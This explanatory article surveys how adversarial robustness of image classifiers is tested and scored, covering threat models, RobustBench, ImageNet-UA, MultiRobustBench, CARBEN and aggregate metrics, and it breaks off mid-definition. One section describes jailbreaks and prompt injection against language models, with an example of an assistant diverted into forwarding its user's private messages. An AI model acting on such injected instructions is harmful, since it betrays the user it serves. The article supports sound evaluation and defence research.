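# Testing AI defences against many attacks, and what the worst-case result shows

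## What does it mean for a model to withstand an attack?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed, so the result depends on which attacks they run. Most papers on defences report tests against one kind of attack or a short list. Multi-attack benchmarks test the same defence against many kinds, including some that its designers did not prepare for. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and is easiest to learn there.

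### One image and one small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Probably the best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved the numbers that make up a photograph up or down by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the label given by GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

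The purpose matters, because random changes of the same size mostly do nothing. For each number in the image, the model's gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every number one step in its harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ε the size of the step. Their explanation of why such a small step is enough starts with a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the image has n numbers and the average weight has size m, then changing each number by ε in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by εmn. Because n can be many thousands, changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not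 linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model withstands attack needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker can change, what they know and what resources they can use. In the GoogLeNet case, the attacker could change any part of the image by up to ε, knew the model completely ("white-box" access) and used a single gradient computation.

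The limit on the change keeps the test fair. An attacker with no limit could swap the panda for a photograph of a real gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct answer. Researchers therefore choose a limit small enough that the true label should stay the same. The size of this limit is the attack strength, ε.

Three bounds are common, and they differ in how they measure the size of the change δ = x′ − x. The examples below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1.

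- The ℓ∞ bound limits the largest single change: max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|) ≤ ε. At the usual strength of 8/255, the attacker may move all 3,072 numbers, but none of them by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.
- The ℓ2 bound limits the straight-line distance between the two images: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε. At the usual strength of 0.5, the attacker may move one number half-way across its range, or all of them by a little over two steps each.
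- The ℓ1 bound limits the total change: |δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ ε. At 2000/255, a strength that some defences train with, the attacker may push seven numbers from one end of their range to the other, or spread the same total so thinly that no number moves a full step.

These sets overlap, but none contains another. Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Many harmless changes fall outside all three sets. Shifting a photograph sideways by a pixel, or tinting it, can change many numbers by a large amount, though any person would still see a panda.

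### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a given attack. Ideally the attack would cover every change inside the bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run a search and count the inputs for which it finds no harmful change. The search can miss harmful changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

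Even a toy example shows the size of this effect. In the guide to their software, Croce and colleagues test one defended model on one set of 50 CIFAR-10 images, with the same ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 for every attack. The model classifies 46 images correctly before any attack, 29 under a simple gradient attack, and 26 under two more carefully designed gradient attacks run one after the other.

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits. Under their attack, an ordinary model misclassified 89.4% of digits, while a model trained on a mix of clean and attacked digits misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, and in one version the error rate was still 86.2%.

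Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of the average, across the data, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low. In practice, the researchers alternate between the two. They attack each batch of training images with many small gradient steps, pulling each image back inside the bound after every step (a method known as projected gradient descent, or PGD), and then update the model on the resulting images.

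If the loss really is small for every change in the allowed set S, no change in S can fool the network. This protection does not extend to changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues defined S with an ℓ∞ bound and left broader notions of similarity between images to future research. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

This kind of training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the models defended against ℓ∞ changes were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unattacked images.

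### The counterparts for language models

Attacks on language models have a different aim from attacks on classifiers, because a language model's output has no single correct label. In a jailbreak, a user words an input so that the model gives help it is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a page might end up forwarding its user's private messages. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

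The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the forbidden answer or action. If testers try 200 harmful requests and get the forbidden result for 30, the ASR is 15%. A lower ASR is better for the defender, whereas robust accuracy should be high. Neither number means much without a measure of how well the model performs on normal inputs. A language model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. For a classifier, robust accuracy should be reported with accuracy on clean images.

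Threat models are harder to carry over from images to text. It still matters whether the attacker knows the model's internals or sees only its replies, and whether they get one attempt or thousands. But rewording a request has no natural ε, because a paraphrase may share hardly a word with the original and still ask for the same thing. Testers therefore tend to describe the attacker's method and number of attempts, where an image researcher would state a bound on the change.

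### One threat model, one strength, one number

Image researchers have a standard way to report a defence. As Bunzel describes it, a paper gives the model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under a standard attack, and compares both with those of earlier models. The robust accuracy applies to one threat model at one attack strength.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, made this convention uniform. It fixes the strength at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and it tests every entry with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four search methods. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different measures of error. Another looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, and the last, Square Attack, works without gradients. Each method runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as correct only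 if it survives all four. That makes AutoAttack much harder to pass than any one search, but all four methods look for the same type of change inside the same bound.

Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences may enter. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Designs that break these rules often make the gradient hard to follow, which defeats standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

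The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard in April 2026 was a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained using 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. It was still first in the rankings that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) quoted in June. An undefended network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%, and the model from Mądry and colleagues' paper has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Bunzel puts the average over 98 defended models at 53.44%.

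Which model has the top score depends on the attacks used and the models listed. *MeanSparse* (2024), the source of the second-ranked entry, adds a filtering step to the Bartoldson network and reports 78.21% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. AutoAttack lowers this to 75.28%, which would be enough for first place, and Bunzel, who goes by the AutoAttack column, calls the filtered network the most robust model. But a gradient attack adjusted to get past the filter lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the filter, and RobustBench ranks by the lowest credible figure. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports an AutoAttack score of 74.97%, higher than the first-ranked entry's, for a model that RobustBench did not list in April.

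These differences of a point or two reflect how well researchers have searched one small region around each image. A score of 73.71% means AutoAttack found no damaging change of at most 8/255 per number for about 74 of every 100 test images. It does not measure how the model handles changes of 12/255, slight bending of the image or shifts in colour.

### A game with two sets of attacks

To describe what happens outside that region, we have to separate the attacks that can occur from those the defender had in mind. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) does this with a game.

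First, the environment, a stand-in for circumstances that the defender does not control, fixes a set K of attacks that can occur when the model is in use. It also fixes K_learner, the set of attacks that the defender knows about, and a tolerance γ. Next, the defender trains a model h, using the training data and only the attacks in K_learner. The attacker then draws on K. The defender wins if

err(h; K) / min over h* of err(h*; K) ≤ γ

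The numerator is the model's error against the attacks in K, and the denominator is the lowest error that any model of the same general class could reach against them. If the best possible model would err on 40% of inputs and γ is 1.5, the defender wins with an error of 60% or less. Dividing by the lowest achievable error keeps a defender from losing merely because the attacks are hard for everyone. The game's definition does not specify how to combine the errors under many attacks into one figure, and the choice between an average and a worst case makes a large difference later on.

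In this game, an attack's strength is part of its definition. If a defender has prepared for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50, a change of 0.51 is outside K_learner, though we would hope it causes only a small loss of accuracy.

Dai and colleagues call it full knowledge when K and K_learner are the same. For example, a defender has full knowledge if they train on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes and then face those three at the strengths used in training. The usual RobustBench entry is a simpler case, because Croce and colleagues match the leaderboard's threat models to the ones defenders train for. The 73.71% score was measured with full knowledge.

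When the defender has no knowledge of the attacker's options, the attacks it prepares for don't overlap with the attacks it faces. Dai and colleagues imagine a defender who expects only invisible changes and trains on small ℓp perturbations, while the real attacker can only paste a visible patch onto part of the picture.

In the intermediate case, partial knowledge, the defender knows some of the attacks in K but not all. For example, an attacker may be allowed to make any change to an image that doesn't alter how a person interprets it. Nobody can fully specify that set of changes, so the defender trains on those that are easy to define mathematically, such as changes within an ℓp bound, and hopes that the protection extends to the rest.

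Unforeseen attacks are those a defence's designers did not use when building it. Dai and colleagues place them under partial knowledge rather than no knowledge, because a new attack adds to K without removing anything from it. Someone who invents a way to fool classifiers by bending images can still use small pixel changes, and will if they work better. The defender's old knowledge is therefore still relevant but incomplete. For image classification, partial knowledge seems the most realistic of the three settings, because full knowledge would require the defender to anticipate every future attack, and no knowledge would require attackers to give up every published method.

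## How is a set of attacks chosen and calibrated?

Building a multi-attack benchmark for images involves choosing the types of change, setting a strength for each, deciding which models qualify, running every attack on every model, and checking that people still recognise the altered pictures. These choices can change a model's score by more than the difference between two defences' scores.

### New attacks for ImageNet

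ImageNet-UA ("unforeseen adversaries") tests classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues introduced it in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), and have since rewritten the paper and enlarged the suite. The current version, from 2023, has 19 attacks, none of which uses an ℓp bound on the pixels. The researchers created 18 of them and adapted the other, Elastic, from a published method for warping images.

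Few published attacks suited a benchmark, so new ones were written. Some of the published attacks used a generative model to produce the altered picture, which makes the size of the change hard to limit. Others relied on slow brute-force search. Most of the usable ones altered colours or warped the image, which is too narrow a range to test whether a defence generalises.

All 19 follow one recipe:

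x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

A is an image effect with adjustable settings δ. The Wood attack, for example, lays concentric rings over the photograph, and δ shifts the inputs to the sine waves that draw them. PGD searches for the settings that raise the model's loss most. The bound ε limits δ, not the change in the pixels, so an attack can alter many pixels by a large amount and stay within the bound.

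Most of the accuracy loss comes from optimising the attack settings. An undefended ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) kept an average accuracy of 55.2% under random settings and 1.6% under optimised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 changes kept 43.2% under random settings and 13.9% under optimised ones. A test with only random settings would therefore have ranked the undefended network above the defended one.

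Eight core attacks determine the benchmark score. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them because they were diverse and worked against both small and large models. Wood, Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Snow overlay the photograph with rings, patterned noise, coloured polygons and snowflakes, respectively. Elastic bends the image, and Pixel coarsens it into blocks. Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. JPEG makes small changes to the compressed image and then decompresses it. The other 11 attacks, which include fog, motion blur and whirlpools, are for tuning defences and fuller tests.

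### Setting the strength

The strengths of different attacks are in different units. The medium setting in ImageNet-UA is 0.25 for Elastic and 15 for Snow, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Each attack therefore needs its own calibration.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the original method, describes how to set the range of strengths for an attack. The tester looks at pictures produced at many strengths and keeps the widest range in which a person can still tell what they show. The tester then runs the attack on models trained against it, because weaker models fail after a slight change, before the attack uses its full allowance. For CIFAR-10, the researchers raised the strength until the accuracy of a model trained against the attack fell below 40%. OpenAI found that too narrow a range can reverse a test's conclusions.

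An attack can also be so strong that almost every model scores near zero, which makes the models impossible to rank. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, used simpler gradient attacks for its main results because AutoAttack pushed nearly all undefended models below 10% accuracy. The simpler attacks separate those models, but a higher score under them is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

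The current ImageNet-UA has three strengths for each attack, which for Elastic are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The main score uses the medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues checked that strength by paying raters to pick the right label for each picture from a set of options or mark the picture as too corrupted. Four people rated each picture, and the majority answer was right for 95.4% of the original photographs and about 91% of the attacked ones.

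Raters did worst on Glitch, getting 80.2% of its pictures right and marking 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the models' errors under Glitch are probably due to information that the attack destroyed. The human figures also set a somewhat high target for models, because raters chose from a list of options, which is easier than naming one of 1,000 classes unaided.

### What ImageNet-UA found

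A model qualifies for ImageNet-UA if attackers can compute its gradients and its designers did not use the test attacks. The researchers tested ordinary networks, adversarially trained ones, and large recent models built without any attack in mind. This table gives the percentage accuracy of four of these models under medium-strength attacks. DINOv2 is a large network that learned from images without labels.

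| Attack | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ (8/255) | ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 (5) | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 86.1 |
| ℓ∞ at 4/255 (PGD) | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
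| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| Mean of the eight core attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 27.7 |

The network trained on ℓ∞ changes kept 38.9% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but averaged 10.0% under the eight unforeseen attacks, while the ℓ2-trained network averaged 13.9% under those eight. The training lowered both networks' clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and neither had any real protection against the Kaleidoscope or Gabor attacks.

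Adversarial training did better in a stronger network. A vision transformer trained on ℓ∞ changes averaged 25.8% accuracy under the unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, averaged 19.2%, even though it scored 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack. General progress in image recognition has therefore made networks somewhat more robust to unforeseen attacks, and an ℓ∞ test does not detect this improvement.

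Some training methods also generalised better than others. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a network trained with a learned noise generator against several ℓp bounds averaged 51.1%, while one trained only on ℓ∞ changes averaged 39.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues raised another network's average from 37.3% to 45.1% by combining ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which blends extra patterns into the training pictures. Neither method used the eight test attacks in training.

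DINOv2's 27.7%, the highest score in the table, may be too high because the core attacks use plain PGD search. The benchmark's 50-step ℓ∞ attack uses the same search, and DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under it, but two stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack reduced that to 0.0% at the same strength. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

### Nine types of change at twenty strengths

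In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues test nine types of change at 20 evenly spaced strengths each, which makes 180 attacks. The full ImageNet-UA repository has more types but far fewer strengths. The test images in MultiRobustBench come from CIFAR-10, because running so many attacks on ImageNet would take too much computation.

| Attack type | What it changes | Top of the range | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
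| ℓ1 | Pixel values, within a limit on the total change | 30 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | Pixel values, within a limit on the straight-line distance | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| ℓ∞ | Pixel values, within a limit on the largest change | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| ReColor | Colours, with similar shifts for neighbouring pixels | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| StAdv | Positions of individual pixels | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Elastic | Positions of pixels, smoothed so that the image bends | 1 | 0.05 |
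| ℓ1 JPEG | The compressed image, within a limit on the total change | 20 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | The compressed image, within a limit on the largest change | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | Anything, within a limit on perceived difference | 0.5 | 0.025 |

LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing the patterns they produce inside a trained network. Dai and colleagues run two searches under a limit on this difference and count an image as correct only if neither search makes the model misclassify it.

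The ranges extend well past the strengths that defenders usually train with. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is more than three times the standard 8/255, and the top ℓ2 strength is five times the standard 0.5. The leaderboard also reports how much of the suite each defence was trained on. For a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes at common strengths, this is 8.84%, or 16 of 181 conditions (15 of the 180 attacks, plus the unattacked images). None of the 16 models was trained on every attack in the suite.

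ImageNet-UA calibrates its attacks in advance. MultiRobustBench instead accounts for each attack's difficulty in the scoring, by comparing a model's accuracy with a baseline for that attack. The baseline is the average accuracy of three small networks (ResNet-18s) that Dai and colleagues trained specifically for the attack.

Running 20 separate tests for every image and attack type would be wasteful, so they use binary search to find the smallest strength that fools the model. Suppose we number the strengths from 1 to 20, and the smallest damaging one is 7. The search might try 10, which fools the model, then 5, which does not, then 7, which does, and finally 6, which does not. Four runs settle the question, and no image needs more than five. If d(x) is the smallest damaging strength for image x, then

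robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

One binary search per image therefore gives the accuracy at all 20 strengths. This shortcut assumes that an attack which works at one strength also works at every higher one. That would be true of an attack that always found a successful change when one existed, as long as the weaker change was still allowed at the higher strength. But an imperfect attack can fail at a high strength even when it would have succeeded at a lower one. The binary search would then move upwards and overestimate the model's robustness.

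Dai and colleagues apply the same entry rules as RobustBench, so their leaderboard excludes defences that rely on random outputs, zero gradients or an optimisation step.

For the 60 ℓp attacks on each model, they save computing time by running only two of AutoAttack's four methods, the targeted version of PGD and the search for the smallest harmful change. The measured accuracy can therefore be the same as or higher than all four methods would give, but not lower. Leaving out the gradient-free Square Attack also makes the test rely more on the entry rules to catch models with misleading gradients.

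The MultiRobustBench website has one CIFAR-10 leaderboard for average performance and another for the worst case. Visitors can also view results for snow, fog, Gabor noise, and uniform changes in hue or brightness. The rankings leave out the uniform colour changes because these changes are much weaker than ReColor.

### Several changes on one picture

Both of these suites apply only one type of change to a test image at a time, but a real photograph might be tilted, badly lit and slightly altered by an attacker at once. In *CARBEN*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) test this case by applying up to six changes to one picture: a rotation, an ℓ∞ change, and shifts in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Each change acts on the output of the one before, so the order affects the result. The automated attack therefore searches for a harmful order as well as harmful settings.

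*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) sets a single fixed range for each type of change to an image. Rotations can be up to 10 degrees either way, brightness can shift by up to 0.2, and saturation and contrast can be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original. Hue can move anywhere on the colour circle. The ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is the usual 8/255.

The top three CIFAR-10 entries in the 2022 paper had these accuracies, in per cent. "Colour and rotation" means the chain without the ℓ∞ change.

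| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Colour and rotation | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on combined changes | 85.37 | 41.92 | 70.33 | 21.70 |
| Trained with generated images | 85.64 | 56.85 | 22.21 | 6.56 |
| Larger network, with 100 million synthetic images | 88.74 | 66.10 | 17.37 | 4.88 |

AutoAttack and the full chain give opposite orders. Hsiung and colleagues also compared rankings of the top ten RobustBench models. The rank correlation with AutoAttack (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.38 for the full chain and 0.16 for colour and rotation alone. Ten models are too few to measure this correlation precisely. The winning entry also had an advantage because it was trained on the kinds of change used in the test.

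Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN applies its colour changes and rotation to the whole image, with one number setting the hue and another the angle. ReColor and StAdv can change different parts of an image differently. Dai and colleagues find CARBEN's changes much weaker than these attacks, even though people notice them more easily, and they doubt that CARBEN scores reflect robustness to many attacks.

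This objection is probably right about each change alone, but not about the chain. Colour and rotation together cut the third model's accuracy from 88.74% to 17.37%, far below its AutoAttack score, though a hue range covering the whole colour circle is hardly subtle. The objection applies better to the winner's 70.33%, which does not measure how that model would handle local recolouring or bending. CARBEN also tests one range per change, so it cannot show how quickly accuracy falls as the changes grow.

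### Suites from 2025 and 2026

Many evaluations still use a narrow set of attacks. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing vision models, uses AutoAttack as its only measure of adversarial robustness. It separately tests models on unusual photographs and altered styles, using fixed datasets that are not optimised against the model under test.

Other recent work has improved the search within ℓp bounds. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes AttackBench, which compares attacks instead of defences. It gives each attack the same budget of queries (forward or backward passes through the model) and measures how close the attack comes to the best result that any attack in the pool achieved. A small group of the 102 attacks did consistently well across nine networks, but results also depended on the software. One of AutoAttack's PGD methods scored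 90.9% of the best possible on CIFAR-10 in one code library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. A benchmark built on the weaker version would overstate every model's robustness to that attack.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds a test suite on this work. The suite covers ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 changes, the last of which limits how many values an attacker may alter but not by how much. Its attacks search for the smallest damaging change to each image, like the binary search in MultiRobustBench, but without a fixed grid of strengths. This produces a curve of accuracy against attack strength.

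Scionis and colleagues found that a defence's rank can depend heavily on the ε chosen for the test. When they moved ε away from RobustBench's standard value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞. A model that does better than another against small changes may do worse against large ones.

They also choose a combination of attacks for a given query budget, so a tester can use more queries to get a tighter estimate. With 4,000 queries per image, their ℓ2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13 defences they had held back for testing. This suite tests changes to pixel values more fully than RobustBench does, but it doesn't include bending, recolouring or snow, so the older suites are still the broader test for those changes.

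### A finite list for an unlimited space

Dai and colleagues point out that infinitely many attacks leave the visible class of an image unchanged. Any benchmark can test only some of them. ImageNet-UA is meant to estimate a model's average accuracy over all the attacks it may face in use, weighted by how likely each is. Nobody knows those likelihoods, so the benchmark gives eight attacks equal weight.

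The choice of the eight attacks affects the conclusions, because a single attack can decide a comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, and the two ResNet-50s in the table above support them, with averages of 13.9% for the ℓ2-trained network and 10.0% for the ℓ∞-trained one. Most of that gap comes from JPEG, where the ℓ2-trained network scored 39.7% and the other 6.9%. Without JPEG, the order reverses, and the averages are 10.2% for the ℓ2-trained network and 10.4% for the ℓ∞-trained one. Other trained models also support the recommendation.

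Adding attacks to a suite can raise or lower the model's average accuracy, depending on whether the new attacks are easier or harder to withstand than the existing ones, but it can only lower the worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. The worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against an attacker who could also use methods outside the suite.

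## How are many results combined into one score?

MultiRobustBench produces 181 accuracies for each model, but a leaderboard can only rank models by one number. Researchers usually report an average over the attacks, the result under the worst single attack, or the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack. The same measurements can give very different values for these scores, because each score describes a different attacker.

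### Average, worst attack and union

Let c(i, P) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack P, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy under P, written acc(P), is the mean of c(i, P) over all the images. The scores are then:

- Average robustness = mean over P of acc(P)
- Worst-attack robustness = min over P of acc(P)
- Union robustness = mean over i of [ min over P of c(i, P) ]

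Worst-attack robustness averages the results over all images for each attack, then takes the lowest average. Union robustness takes the lowest result for each image first and then averages, so an image counts only if the defence holds against every attack.

Suppose we run three attacks on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it.

| Attack | Images it fools | Accuracy |
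|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 7 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 90% |

The average robustness is (60 + 50 + 90) / 3, or 67%. The worst single attack is B, so the worst-attack robustness is 50%. Only images 9 and 10 survive all three attacks, which makes the union robustness 20%.

The model scores 67% against an attacker who picks one of the three methods at random. It scores 50% against an attacker who knows that B works best against this model but has to use it on every image. It scores 20% against an attacker who can choose a different method for each image, for example by trying all three on a private copy of the model and sending whichever picture fools it.

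Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the average and the union in terms of error rates. They say that the average shows most clearly how robustness to one type of change trades off against robustness to another, but that the union is the more natural measure for security. This seems right, since a real attacker has no reason to choose the type of change at random.

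Adding a weak attack can affect each score differently. Attack C raises the average from 55% to 67%, leaves the worst-attack score at 50% and lowers the union from 30% to 20%.

The union also needs more data than the other two scores, because the tester has to record the result for each image. A reader can't work out the union from a table of accuracies. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, notes that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. In our example, the three accuracies alone would allow a union anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the sets of fooled images overlap.

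Often, many of the images that survive one attack fall to another. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports that its defence had an accuracy of 28.40% under ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was 18.23%, so more than a third of the images that survived the ℓ1 attack fell to at least one of the others.

The average can also hide a much lower worst-case accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several ℓp bounds and found that the average accuracy was 12.3 percentage points below the accuracy under ℓ∞ alone. The worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it.

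Papers use "worst case" for both the worst-attack score and the union, so the term alone doesn't identify which score is being reported. Either score also depends on the strength of the attacks. *S2O* gives two union scores for its method, one with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and the other with 8/255, so the two scores measure defence against attackers of different strengths.

Even the union doesn't cover an attacker who mixes methods on one picture. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who uses part of the allowance on one type of change and the rest on another, such as half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation. For a linear classifier and two ℓp bounds, they prove that a mixture does no more damage than the better of the two types alone, because the damage from each type grows in proportion to its share of the allowance. But in a simple model of the data, they prove that mixing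 ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts fools linear classifiers more often than using whichever of the two works better, and they saw the same pattern in networks trained on real images.

### When one attack is hard for every model

Raw accuracy can mislead when the attacks in a suite differ in difficulty. For the original 2019 ImageNet-UA paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks against each attack. Under the strongest JPEG attack, the best of these dedicated networks reached 1.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing among the test's 100 classes. Under the strongest fog attack, the best reached 64.7%.

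A defence that scores 1% under both the JPEG and fog attacks is about as good against JPEG as a model built for the purpose, but has failed badly against fog. Its raw accuracies don't distinguish the two cases. Dai and colleagues point out that if the best possible model can only guess under one of the attacks, we should expect every model's union accuracy to be at or below the level of guessing, however well it handles the rest.

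The usual method is to divide a defence's accuracy by the accuracy of a dedicated model under the same attack. Suppose a defence has these results under two attacks, D and E.

| Attack | Defence's accuracy | Dedicated model's accuracy | Ratio × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20% | 80% | 25 |
| E | 10% | 12% | 83 |

The defence has its lowest raw accuracy against attack E. When each accuracy is divided by that of a model trained for that attack, D gives the lowest score, because the defence is only a quarter as accurate as the model trained for D. Someone trying to improve the defence should probably start with D, where accuracy could rise a lot.

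Someone deciding whether to use the model should still look at its 10% accuracy against E. An attacker who can use E will fool it nine times out of ten, and knowing that other models would do almost as badly doesn't reduce that risk. A high ratio may not reflect any skill. On CIFAR-10, a program that labels every picture "cat" is right 10% of the time under any attack, so it would also get a ratio of 83 against E.

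### UAR and mUAR

The original ImageNet-UA score uses this division. Kang and colleagues call the dedicated model's result the adversarial training accuracy (ATA), which is the best accuracy they could reach against an attack at a given strength by training on that attack. They let the training strength differ from the test strength because this sometimes gives a better model.

For each attack A they test six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, and compute the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

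UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

Acc is the accuracy of the defence under test. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of six UARs:

mUAR = [ UAR(ℓ1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor) ] / 6

An undefended ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 14.0, and the best ℓ2-trained one had 50.7. Roughly speaking, the ℓ2-trained network did half as well against these attacks as models trained specifically against each one.

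UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, which keeps very hard attacks from distorting the score. The ATA values for JPEG, from the weakest attack to the strongest, are 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8 and 1.1. A defence that matched the first five and got 2.2% on the last would have a ratio of 200 at the top strength, though it would classify only about one more image in a hundred correctly. Averaging the six ratios would give it a score of 117, while its UAR would be 100.3, which reflects the small gain much more fairly.

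A drawback of UAR is that it depends mostly on the weaker attacks. The two strongest JPEG attacks account for only about a tenth of the denominator, so a defence could fail completely against both and still score 90. To keep different attacks comparable, Kang and colleagues choose the six strengths of each attack so that its ATA values fall in roughly the same way as those for ℓ∞.

The 2023 version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, drops the earlier score's division and uses the plain mean accuracy over the eight core attacks, called UA2. This score is easier to understand and requires no dedicated models. But an attack under which every model scores close to zero hardly affects the ranking, and an attack with a wide spread of accuracies can dominate it, as JPEG did in the comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

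### The competitiveness ratio

MultiRobustBench divides at every strength separately. Write acc(h, P) for the accuracy of defence h under attack P, and ref(P) for the dedicated accuracy. Dai and colleagues then define two versions of the competitiveness ratio (CR):

- CR-average = 100 × mean over P of [ acc(h, P) / ref(P) ]
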